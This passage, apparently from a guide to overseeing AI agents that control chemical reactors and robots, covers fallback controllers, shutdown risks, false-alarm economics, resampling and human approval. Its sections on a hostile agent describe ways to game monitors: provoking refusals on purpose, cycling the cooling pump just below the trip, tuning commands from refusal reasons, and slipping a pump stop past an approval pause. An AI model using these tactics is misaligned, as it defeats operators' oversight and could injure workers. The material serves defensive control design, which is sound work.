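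*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing methods for designing fallback controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe course. For the reactor, a fallback that would eventually cool the vessel is no use if the temperature passes 90 °C first.

The recoverable region also shrinks when equipment breaks. In one of *OperAItor*'s faults, the hydrogen vent can open only a fifth of the way, even when the safety function correctly commands it to open fully. If the reactor's standby pump is under repair, the fallback may be unable to handle a loss of cooling at any temperature, so operators should limit or withdraw the agent before the repair starts.

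A fallback can take over partially. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover with three zones based on its distance from obstacles. The trusted controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the first zone and 1 m/s in the second, and in the third it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. A plant could respond in similar stages, for example by first refusing setpoint increases, then taking over the cooling, and only then dumping the batch.

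### Shutdown and restart

Stopping a chemical plant and starting it again are among the more dangerous things its operators do, so a shutdown is not a safe answer to every doubt. The CSB calls both "significantly more hazardous" than normal running. Its digest cites a 1995 industry book, which found that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, and a 2010 study, which found that half of process safety incidents in refining happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

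These figures are old, and the first relies on a 1992 survey of large property losses. They also don't isolate the effect of stopping. Plants often shut down because something has already gone wrong, so some of the accidents would probably have happened anyway. But the pattern is consistent. CSB (2005) counted 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998. Only three happened during the startup of continuous equipment, but those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The board notes that many automatic systems run under manual control during startup, while many other activities are going on.

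Later accidents fit the same pattern. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Commends AFPM for Voluntary Action* (2026) describes a 2018 explosion and fire at a Wisconsin refinery while operators were shutting down a unit. The accident injured 36 workers and caused more than $550 million in damage. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2025) describes a 2023 fire during the startup of a renewable diesel unit in California. The fire severely burned an employee and caused about $350 million in damage.

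Even switching to spare equipment can be dangerous. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) describes a Louisiana plant with two heat exchangers, one in use and one in reserve. In 2013 the flow through the first one fell, so operators turned to the intended fallback and started sending hot water to the spare. Hydrocarbons had collected inside the spare with no way out, and the heat vaporised them until the exchanger burst. The explosion killed two people and injured 167.

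Restarting may be harder still if operators rely on an AI agent. In 2008, two workers died in West Virginia when a pesticide unit exploded during a restart after an upgrade to its control system. According to the CSB, nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment beforehand, and the operators lacked training on the new controls. If the monitor shuts a plant down because the agent's behaviour looks suspicious, the operators may have to restart it without the agent's help, so they need to practise this.

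Shutdown can still be the right response when the alternative is a runaway reaction. The Toledo refinery needed to shut down and didn't. But a shutdown carries safety risks as well as financial costs, and operators should account for both when they decide how sensitive to make a monitor.

### Which failures a response can still rescue

The response to a refused command also affects whether a monitor is worth having. Researchers usually judge a robot's failure monitor by how well it distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether acting on the monitor's alarms would help.

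They ran two robot policies on simulated object-handling tasks and saved the complete state of the robot, its surroundings and the policy every eight or ten steps. They then tried different responses from the saved states, producing 128,340 simulated branches from 1,562 original attempts. One response let the policy continue. The other was a fixed recovery manoeuvre in which the arm froze, lowered and released anything it was gripping, backed away and settled before the policy resumed. A saved state counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing the task from there was at least 50 percent.

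Of the 66 attempts that failed on the main test set for one policy, only 14 had passed through any state from which continuing would probably have worked. With the recovery manoeuvre also available, the number rose to 34. Where a failure was recoverable, the typical last chance to act came at step 44 of 220 for continuing and at step 64 for the manoeuvre. But a simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while did so at step 133 on average, too late for either response to help in many of the failures.

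The manoeuvre did not always help. For the second policy, the manoeuvre and continuing could each rescue 25 of 55 failures. When the researchers weakened the first policy by adding errors to its movements, the manoeuvre rescued fewer failures than continuing did. In one test, the manoeuvre rescued 43 of 51 failures and continuing rescued 50. In another, the manoeuvre rescued 41 of 87 and continuing rescued 51. A fallback that helps under some conditions can do harm under others, so engineers need to test it under the conditions in which the monitor will use it.

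### Why stop and reset can afford so few false alarms

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a robot could afford if each alarm stopped the attempt and reset the task. They gave a reset a cost of 1 and a typical successful attempt a cost of 0.1. About 13.7 percent of the first policy's attempts failed, all by running out of time after 220 steps, which cost about 0.23. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could save no more than that. A false alarm cost about 1.3, because the robot needed a reset and then another try. The break-even rate is therefore roughly:

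(0.137 / 0.863) × (0.23 / 1.3) = 2.8 percent

The first fraction is the number of failures for each success, and the second compares the saving with the waste. An ideal detector could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts before the waste exceeded the saving, depending on which of the two policies was used and when the false alarms came.

Real monitors did worse because their alarms came later. The simple monitor caught 88 percent of the first policy's failures, but so late that using it would have been worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in no more than 1.0 percent of successes. It raised them in about 7 percent. A timer that stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168, without using any observations of the robot, did better.

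When the same alarms triggered the recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset, the extra cost was 3 to 13 times smaller. Even so, on the two main test sets, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. One type of monitor did better in three of six tests on the weakened policy, which failed more often.

These results come entirely from simulation, with penalties the researchers assumed. More importantly for machinery, the failures wasted time but broke nothing. If a robot's failure could injure someone, stopping early would be worth far more than 0.23 of a reset, and more false alarms would be worth tolerating. The results also don't cover policies that fail deliberately.

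### A break-even calculation for a plant

The same reasoning works when the harm is rare and expensive. If harmful commands are rare, then approximately:

break-even false-alarm rate = (chance of a harmful command × share caught × damage) / cost of one response

Suppose 1 command in 100,000 would cause $2 million of damage, and the monitor catches 80 percent of these. For each command it checks, it prevents an average of

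0.00001 × 0.8 × $2,000,000 = $16

of damage. If the response to every alarm is a stop that costs $20,000, the monitor pays for itself only if its false-alarm rate is below 16 / 20,000, or 0.08 percent. If the response is a hold that costs $200, it can afford false alarms on up to 16 / 200, or about 8 percent, of commands.

At 288 commands a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.08 percent produces one false alarm about every four days, and a rate of 8 percent produces 23 a day. A monitor that raised false alarms on 1 percent of commands would lose $184 per command if each alarm stopped the plant, but gain $14 per command if each alarm led to a hold. A cheap and safe fallback therefore lets engineers use monitors they would otherwise reject as too sensitive.

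The fallback has to be safe as well as cheap. A short hold prevents the damage from a bad catalyst dose, but holding the command to start the standby pump may cause damage. If holds prevented only half of the damage from the harmful commands that the monitor caught, the break-even rate would fall from 8 percent to 4 percent. Most holds would also have to end without a person's help, because 23 false alarms a day is nearly twice what the experts can review.

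Restart accidents add to the cost of a stop, on top of the lost production. If each stop had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $5 million accident, its average cost would rise from $20,000 to $25,000, and the break-even rate would fall to 0.064 percent.

The least reliable number in the calculation is the chance that a command is harmful, because nobody has measured it and a hostile agent can choose it. If only 1 command in a million were harmful, both limits would be ten times stricter. Operators should repeat the calculation with several rates and be wary of a response that makes sense at only one of them. Where people could be hurt, a low expected loss shouldn't justify leaving out a protection.

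### Whether an agent can gain by provoking refusals

The calculation assumes false alarms are accidental, but an agent could cause them deliberately. If every suspicious command stopped the reactor at a cost of $20,000, an agent that issued one a day would cause $7.3 million in losses a year without getting any harmful command past the monitor. The operators would also have to restart the reactor every day.

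A less disruptive fallback reduces the agent's reward for triggering it but doesn't eliminate that reward. Suppose the agent can stop the main cooling pump, and control returns to it automatically whenever the vessel has cooled to 62 °C. The agent stops the pump, the monitor switches to the standby pump at 78 °C, and the temperature peaks at 82.5 °C before that pump takes effect. If the vessel then takes about 16 minutes to cool, the agent can repeat the cycle every half hour, or 48 times a day. Each cycle stays below the trip and looks like a success for the fallback, but many cycles could ruin the product, wear out the standby pump and strain the vessel through repeated heating and cooling.

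A fallback that worked before can also fail if it is overused. CSB describes a tank at a plastics plant in Georgia that received partly reacted material whenever other equipment had trouble during a startup or shutdown. During a failed startup in 2001, workers sent an unusually large amount to the tank. The material kept reacting, foamed up and blocked the vent, so pressure built. About 12 hours after the startup, workers tried to open the tank, and the cover blew off and killed three of them. The example reactor's dump tank could become dangerous in a similar way if an agent could trigger a second dump before anyone emptied the tank.

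Experiments with Simplex designs give some reason for optimism. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that a simulated local power grid stayed safe even when its neural controller was under attack. Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack on their rover by doubling the speed commands from its neural network. The trusted controller capped the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop. But this crude attack does not test an agent that chooses when to force a switch between controllers, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

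Engineers can test for this by assuming that the agent can trigger the fallback on purpose. They should start the fallback from the worst states the agent could create, trigger it again as soon as control returns to the agent, and continue until something runs out or wears out. For the reactor, the test would show how many times the standby pump can start in a day, how much unreacted feed builds up over several cycles, and how long the plant can run on the fallback alone. Engineers can do most of this in simulation, but to measure wear on the pump they will need the manufacturer's figures or tests on the real equipment.

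The results should determine how often the agent can get control back. If the fallback can safely take over ten times a day, operators might return control to the agent automatically after the first two takeovers and require a person's approval after the third, much as with the rover after a full stop. The fallback then has to run the plant until somebody is available, perhaps overnight. If it can do that safely, an agent that keeps triggering refusals mainly loses access, and the plant loses any extra production the agent was providing.

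## Ask the AI agent for another proposal

When a command is refused, the monitoring software can ask the AI agent for another proposal before resorting to the fallback. If the monitor accepts it, the plant carries on as usual. This is called resampling, and on machinery it works only before the first irreversible step.

The reactor's catalyst cannot be taken back once the doser opens. Before then, the software can discard a bad dose command and ask the agent for another without any effect on the reactor. Afterwards, a new proposal can only respond to the catalyst already in the vessel. A doser that adds the catalyst in five separate portions gives the software four more chances to ask, but each new proposal can change only the portions not yet added.

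Every attempt also takes time. Suppose the agent needs 30 seconds to make a proposal and a simulation needs 90 seconds to check it. After a loss of cooling, there is then time for five attempts in the ten minutes available, and the vessel warms by 3 °C during each. A proposal that was right at 63 °C may be wrong at 72 °C, so each attempt should start from fresh readings. Meanwhile, the fallback can start the standby pump.

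### A fresh draw or a correction

The software can ask again in two ways. It can get a fresh draw by repeating the original request without mentioning the monitor's refusal. The answer may differ because language models and many robot policies choose their outputs partly at random. The software can also ask for a correction by returning the rejected proposal with the reasons for the refusal.

Sending corrections makes sense when an honest agent has left something off the form, because a new proposal made without them might omit it again. Such feedback may have helped the weakest model in *OperAItor*, which allowed up to four proposals per decision.

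A hostile agent can use the reasons for a refusal to adjust the command as well as the form. Suppose the monitor refuses a command because the simulation predicts 91 °C, just above the trip temperature. If the refusal message includes that figure, the agent can adjust the command until the forecast falls to 89 °C and keep the rest of its plan. Drawing a fresh proposal without giving reasons reveals nothing, provided the agent can't tell that it is answering a second time. The software should therefore remove the first request from the agent's memory and keep the refusal out of any log the agent can read.

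None of these studies compares the two methods. A sensible compromise is to explain clerical faults to the agent, such as a missing field or a misspelt pump name, and to sample a new proposal when the monitor refuses a command as dangerous. In both cases the operators should keep the rejected proposal, because it is evidence about the agent even though it was never carried out.

### What a second proposal changes

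Suppose 5 percent of the agent's proposals are harmful. The monitor catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones. If it simply blocks what it flags, the share of harmful commands that get through is

0.05 × 0.20 = 1.0 percent

and the share of decisions that go to the fallback is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9 percent

Suppose the software asks the agent for a second proposal whenever the monitor flags the first, and the two proposals are independent. The monitor then examines a second proposal in 5.9 percent of decisions and lets a harmful one through in 1 percent of those, so the share of all decisions in which a harmful proposal gets through rises slightly, to 1.06 percent. The fallback takes over only if the monitor flags both proposals, in 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.35 percent, of decisions.

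The result is different if the two proposals are always of the same kind, so that the second is harmful whenever the first was. If the monitor's errors are still independent, a harmful command gets two chances to slip past:

0.05 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 1.8 percent

The table applies these rates to the reactor's 288 daily commands.

| Arrangement | Harmful commands carried out | Decisions sent to the fallback |
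|---|---|---|
| Block only | 1.0% (2.9 a day) | 5.9% (17 a day) |
| One resample, independent of the first proposal | 1.06% (3.1 a day) | 0.35% (1 a day) |
| One resample, always of the same kind as the first | 1.8% (5.2 a day) | 3.2% (9 a day) |
| One resample, same proposal and same verdict | 1.0% (2.9 a day) | 5.9% (17 a day) |

With the monitor's settings unchanged, resampling can't reduce the harm below what blocking alone allows. The 1.0 percent that the monitor missed the first time has already gone through, and a second attempt can only add to it. Resampling does restore availability, because the plant spends much less time on its fallback.

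Operators can trade some of that availability for safety by making the monitor stricter. Suppose it now catches 95 percent of harmful proposals but wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. Blocking alone would send about 14 percent of decisions to the fallback, which might be too many. With one independent resample, only 2.0 percent go to the fallback and 0.29 percent end in a harmful command. Both figures are lower than those for the original monitor with blocking alone. Even if the second proposal is always of the same kind as the first, harmful or good, only 0.49 percent of decisions end in a harmful command, though 5.5 percent go to the fallback.

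Whether a second proposal is likely to repeat the first one's fault depends on what caused it. A slip caused by an unlucky random choice may not recur, but an agent that misread a valve's position will probably misread it again, and if a saboteur has waited for unreacted feed to build up, the feed will still be there a minute later. False alarms can also repeat. Rosenthal's gate on the distillation column often rejected the correct setpoint because its limit was set wrongly, and new proposals would not have corrected the limit.

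In an extreme case, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took 61 failed attempts by a simulated robot arm and restarted its policy from saved moments in each, without random variation. The policy never succeeded, as one would expect when a policy does the same thing in the same situation. When the arm first performed the recovery manoeuvre, 31 of the 61 attempts became recoverable. If the agent keeps proposing the same bad command, changing the situation may therefore help more than asking again.

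### The danger of repeated attempts

A monitor that looks reliable for one attempt can be weak against several. If a check wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful proposals, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one in four tries is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 percent

A limit of four attempts per decision is not enough, because the reactor's agent makes a new decision every five minutes. It could make 48 attempts in an hour, and the chance that at least one harmful proposal passes would be about 91 percent. The limit should therefore cover all attempts at the same kind of command over a period, such as two proposals for each scheduled catalyst dose.

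A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same command in the same state, so the agent can't get past it by repetition alone. But the agent can vary the amount or the timing until it finds a harmful command that the rule allows. Repetition is more likely to work on a language model used as a judge, since the model may approve a command it refused earlier. The software can prevent this by recording each refused command and refusing similar ones until the plant's state changes.

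Even without a hostile agent, a larger pool of proposals can expose a checker's mistakes. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) generated up to 64 possible movements for each of 1,000 recorded robot situations, let different checkers choose the best, and measured how far each choice was from the expert's actual movement. V-GPS, an older checker, chose better as the pool grew to eight movements but worse beyond that, because larger pools contained more bad movements that it scored highly. RoboMonkey's own checker kept improving up to 64, where its choices had 21 percent less error than the policy's single default action.

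Besides capping the attempts, engineers can make the threshold stricter after each refusal. Suppose the check passes 5 percent of harmful proposals on the first attempt, and that rate halves with each further attempt. The chance of a harmful proposal getting through in four tries is then 9.1 percent, compared with 18.5 percent if the rate stays at 5 percent. It can never exceed 10 percent, however many attempts follow. The later checks will refuse more good proposals too, but few decisions reach them.

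When the agent runs out of attempts, the software should defer to the fallback or a person. Deferring after one or two refusals makes sense for a catalyst dose, which can safely wait half an hour. The agent can have a few more attempts at a small setpoint change, since an operator can reverse a mistake.

### Choosing among several robot actions

Robotics researchers often request several proposals at once instead of waiting for one to be refused. In *VeriSpace* (2026), a robot policy suggests several actions, a verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Unlike with resampling, the robot acts even if every candidate is dangerous, unless engineers also set a minimum score.

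RoboMonkey draws five actions from a policy. It uses their average and spread to generate 16 candidate movements, takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should be open, and has a vision-language model choose the best candidate. In 40 trials on a real robot, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the policy alone. Each decision took about 650 milliseconds, roughly half a second more than generating a single action. The 16 candidates all lie around the original five actions, so if those five share a mistake, the candidates probably will too.

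A much smaller verifier can also work. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one on a robot policy's own past successes and failures and used it to choose between two sampled actions. In 150 trials on a real robot, the success rate rose from 44.7 to 67.3 percent. The largest gain was for putting a soft toy on a plate, from 64 to 94 percent. The gain for taking a cube out of a drawer was small enough to be due to chance.

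The simulated tests included a control in which the robot picked one of the two actions at random. It succeeded 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent when it sampled only one action and 82.3 percent when the verifier chose between two. A second sample therefore did not help without a way to tell which action was better. The verifier raised the median time per decision only from 681 to 718 milliseconds, including the time to run the simulator. A decision took 27.7 seconds when GPT-5 chose and 7.4 seconds when GPT-6 chose, and neither led to more successes than the small verifier.

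If a call to GPT-5 or GPT-6 failed three times, the robot carried out the first candidate unchecked. That is reasonable in a simulation that measures success rates, but on real machinery, a check that fails to run should count as a refusal. Otherwise, an agent that could disrupt the verifier would have its next command approved automatically.

Rewording the request may make the candidates less alike. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, found that rewording a robot's instruction produced a wider range of actions than repeating the same words, and that doing both worked better still. They prepared the rewordings before the task began, which kept the extra delay small, and reported a 45-point rise in real-robot success when a verifier chose among the results. Rewording is a promising way to get past an honest misunderstanding,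 but an agent with a settled harmful aim could pursue it under any wording.

*Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the model's own confidence, instead of a separate verifier, to select among sampled actions. This may improve an error-prone policy, but it does not safeguard against an untrusted one, which could assign high confidence to a harmful action.

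### Disagreement as a warning

Sampling several proposals can also reveal a problem before anyone chooses one. If the reactor's agent suggests setpoints of 60, 60, 61 and 60 °C for the same readings, the proposals at least agree. If it suggests 52, 60, 68 and 74 °C, an expert should probably look at the plant.

The spread of the answers can be a misleading measure of disagreement. Suppose a robot has to go around an obstacle, and four of its eight sampled movements pass 30 cm to the left and four pass 30 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 30 cm, although both routes are fine. If the eight movements are instead scattered evenly between those two points, the standard deviation is only about 20 cm, even though some of them head straight for the obstacle.

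Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore use entropy, which measures how many different answers there are, not how far apart they lie. They sort the sampled actions into bins. If pᵢ is the share in bin i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The two good routes give an entropy of 1, and eight movements in eight different bins give 3. Their system raises an alarm only if entropy stays high and the camera's view is also unlike those in successful runs, because entropy can rise briefly in a familiar scene and a policy can cope well with a new one. They set both thresholds using only successful runs, so they don't need to make the robot fail first. They report predicting failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five test environments.

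Disagreement between plans made at different times is also informative. Robot policies usually plan several steps, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *ActProbe* (2026) measures the squared difference between the overlapping parts, which requires only one sample per plan. STAC, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, compares batches of sampled plans and adds up the differences during the task. In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

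STAC did much worse in simulated tests where the policy was mostly consistent but wrong, catching only 44 percent of failures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested an alarm based on the spread of eight sampled actions. It interrupted only 2.3 percent of successful attempts, but on the main test sets neither it nor their other monitors did clearly better than never intervening.

Checking for disagreement between proposals has the same weakness against sabotage as resampling. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful dose at random 5 percent of the time, and the software draws five proposals for each decision. If the first is harmful, there is an 81 percent chance that the other four are harmless, which makes the harmful dose stand out. But if an agent proposes that dose whenever unreacted feed has built up, all five proposals would match, so agreement between samples shouldn't exempt a command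 from the other checks.

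## Choose which commands need a person's approval

Automatic checks and repeated proposals won't settle every case, so operators will want a person to approve some commands before the equipment acts. If they ask about too many commands, the answers become careless, and if they ask about an urgent one, the wait itself may cause the accident. Four questions narrow the choice:

1. Is the worst outcome severe? If not, fixed limits and automatic checks are enough.
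2. Is the command irreversible? If operators can undo it within the time to harm, it can go ahead under observation.
3. Can it safely wait for the slowest likely answer? If not, engineers should decide beforehand when a fallback controller will send it.
4. Can the reviewer see enough to judge it? If not, the AI agent should not have the command until engineers have supplied the missing evidence.

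A command needs approval if all four answers are yes. For the reactor, most of the answers come from the table the engineers made when they sorted the commands.

| Command | Severe? | Irreversible? | Can it wait? | Can a reviewer judge it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the setpoint by 1 °C | No, below the 67.5 °C cap | No | Yes | Yes | No approval below the cap |
| Start the standby pump | No | No | Not after a loss of cooling | Yes | No approval |
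| Cut the feed | No, at worst a spoiled batch | No | Not after a loss of cooling | Yes | No approval |
| Dose catalyst | Yes | Yes | Yes, for half an hour | Only with an estimate of the unreacted feed | Approval |
| Dump the batch | Yes, because it also fills the dump tank | Yes | Only while the cooling works | Yes | Approval in normal running |

When the cooling fails, the dump command moves to a different category. The agent should then no longer be able to issue it, and the fallback should open the valve at a temperature the engineers have chosen, unless an expert acts first.

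### How many requests a person can handle

A person who had to approve all 288 daily commands would get a request every five minutes. If that person supervised ten such reactors, a request would arrive every 30 seconds. If only catalyst doses needed approval, the ten reactors would send 30 requests a day, or one every 48 minutes.

An alarm, like a request for approval, interrupts an operator and calls for a decision, so alarm guidance offers a rough comparison. The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, an industry guide, and ISA-18.2, a standard that accident investigators use as a benchmark, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*. The magazine Chemical Engineering reports that both set 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. EEMUA's target for steady running is no more than one alarm every ten minutes, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm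 management*. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, meaning more than the operator can handle.

One reactor's 288 requests a day come to 12 an hour, which is the maximum and leaves no room for actual alarms. Ten reactors would produce 20 requests every ten minutes, twice the flood level, all day. Requests to approve thirty doses a day would use about a tenth of the hourly maximum.

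People may also find it harder to stay alert when approving commands than when responding to alarms, because an alarm usually means that something is wrong, while nearly every approval request is for a harmless command. If 1 command in 100,000 is harmful, someone who approves 288 a day will see a harmful one about once a year.

Judging a request properly takes time too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or rejected 12 actions by a software agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a short description, people took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55 percent of the bad actions. With the best of four displays, they took 33 seconds and approved 24 percent. A reviewer who gets a request every 30 seconds could keep up only with one of the two barest displays, and people using those approved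 43 to 55 percent of the bad actions.

### Fatigue and automation bias

Those volunteers worked for about 20 minutes, and people seem to get worse at reviewing commands over longer periods. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents and found that weak review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

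Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, can also lead reviewers to approve commands they should reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a command should therefore take no more work than approving it. If only a rejection requires a written reason, tired reviewers will tend to approve.

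How far this applies to plant operators is less clear. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a review which found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence, or none, in studies where experts did tasks like their real work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used paid online workers with no stake in the result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Experienced operators will probably do better than online workers, but none of these studies tested whether people can stay alert for a bad command that comes once a year.

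### Limits, plans and second opinions

Operators can reduce the number of commands they have to approve by approving a range once and letting the gate enforce it. Software companies do something similar when they let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval prompts in its coding tool by 84 percent.

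However, fewer prompts don't necessarily produce better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group had to approve or deny each action. Another first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which lowered the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. The share of overreaching actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this second group. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 when prompted.

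The groups differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the difference. But a standing rule saves effort only if it leaves no decision for later, as with "refuse setpoints above 67.5 °C". Under a rule like "ask about setpoints above 62 °C", someone still has to decide, and at a busier moment.

The experts can also reduce their load by reviewing each reactor's three daily doses in advance as one plan. Ten reactors would then need ten reviews a day instead of 30, which is within the experts' limit of 12 if a plan takes no longer to review than a single command. If a plan takes twice as long, they can cover only six reactors.

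A second reviewer helps if the two people judge separately. Suppose each approves 24 percent of harmful commands, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best display. Two independent reviewers would both approve

0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8 percent

If the second reviewer simply follows the first half of the time, the figure is

0.24 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24) = 14.9 percent

The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's answer. Requiring a second approval also blocks more legitimate commands. Each volunteer with that display approved 86 percent of legitimate actions, so two would both approve only 74 percent. Two-person approval suits rare commands that can wait, such as a dose outside the day's plan. Many critical sites already require a second expert to check changes that people make to industrial networks, according to the Finnish magazine ETN. The network manager it interviewed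 wants the same check for changes made by AI, and wants reviewers to see a plan for reversing each change before they approve it.

Some commands should be off limits to the agent, even with approval. Koelemij's list of trip settings, shutdown logic and bypasses is a good start. Engineers should add sensor calibration, the list of commands that need approval, and the agent's own permissions. A reviewer relies on all of these to judge later requests, so one mistaken approval could make every later approval unreliable.

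### What the reviewer must see

Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four displays shows what kind of information helps people reject bad actions. The first display gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one place. The approval rate for bad actions fell from 55 percent with the first display to 43, 33 and 24 percent with the second, third and fourth.

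Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last drop, from 33 to 24 percent, could be chance, since only 20 people used each display. The fourth display also gave no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either display. For a catalyst dose, the reviewer should therefore see an estimate of the unreacted feed, not a list of events to work it out from.

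A request for a dose could contain four things:

| What the reviewer sees | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements | 60 °C, cooling on, 40 litres of unreacted feed instead of the usual 10 | Sensors that the agent cannot alter |
| Forecast effect | A peak of 84 °C, compared with 66 °C after a normal dose | The digital twin |
| Alternative | Stop the feed and add one-fifth of the dose | The engineers' written procedure |
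| Time left | 22 minutes before holding the dose becomes unsafe | A timer outside the agent |

An automatic limit of 86 °C on the forecast temperature would let this dose through. A person who sees that the temperature would peak 18 °C higher than usual, and that a smaller dose is available, has good reason to refuse it.

The person approving a command should see the agent's own explanation last, if at all. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

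If a rule can recognise that a command is harmful, software should refuse it without asking a person. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions automatically, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 percent.

### When an approval lapses

A plant keeps changing while a person reviews a command. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how quickly correct approvals go out of date in five simulated computer systems, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. After eight simulation steps, 3.4 to 24.7 percent of the approvals had become wrong, depending on the system.

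Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime:

lifetime = distance from the limit / recent rate of change

This reduced the share of outdated approvals to between 0 and 1.8 percent. Suppose the reactor may receive catalyst only below 66 °C. At 62 °C, with the temperature drifting by 0.2 °C a minute, an approval would stay valid for 20 minutes.

The method reacts slowly to a sudden fault, because it averages the rate of change over time and gives the newest reading a weight of only 10 percent. If the cooling fails, the vessel is at 63.5 °C a minute later, and the averaged rate is

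0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.33 °C a minute

The calculated remaining lifetime is 7.6 minutes, although the vessel will pass 66 °C in 1 minute 40 seconds. Shraga and colleagues call the method a heuristic, not a safety guarantee.

The gate should therefore check the plant again immediately before the write. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, a person's approval updates the record, and the software then evaluates the action again against current conditions before deciding whether to release it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) adds that an approval should work only once and become void if the target, the value or the relevant state changes.

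Two approvals can also conflict even if each is correct on its own. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of two purchases that each fit the remaining budget but together exceed it. Similarly, two reactors could share a cooling supply that has only enough spare capacity for one dose at a time. If a reviewer approves a dose for each reactor within a minute, the gate has to hold the second dose until the first has finished reacting.

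None of this works if the agent can send commands to the doser without going through the gate. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only the final gate should hold the credential (the password or key) that authorises the action. The gate also compares the command with a stored record of what the reviewer saw and approved. The paper tests the design on records of past work, such as code reviews, not on a live approval system.

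### Two audits of approval software

Software that pauses for approval may not stop the agent's other actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, if the agent requested two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause. The reactor's agent could request a dose and stop the cooling pump in one step. The pump would run down while the reviewer looked at normal readings, and rejecting the dose would not restart it.

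Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did. When real language models performed tasks designed to allow the problem, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so honest agents may seldom trigger the problem, but a hostile agent could trigger it at will. Some frameworks also let an action finish after someone cancelled it, or repeated a completed action when the software resumed, which on the reactor could mean a second dose.

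Khan offers a repair tool and so has an interest in the problem, but the tests are simple programs that anyone can rerun.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, examined what happens after both approvals and rejections. In 300 paired retail tasks, three language models never carried out a rejected action, but they left seven approved ones unfinished. Among 59 publicly shared workflows that the researchers could compare, four acted after a rejection. Three of those never checked the answer, and the fourth marked the item as approved even when the person had rejected it.

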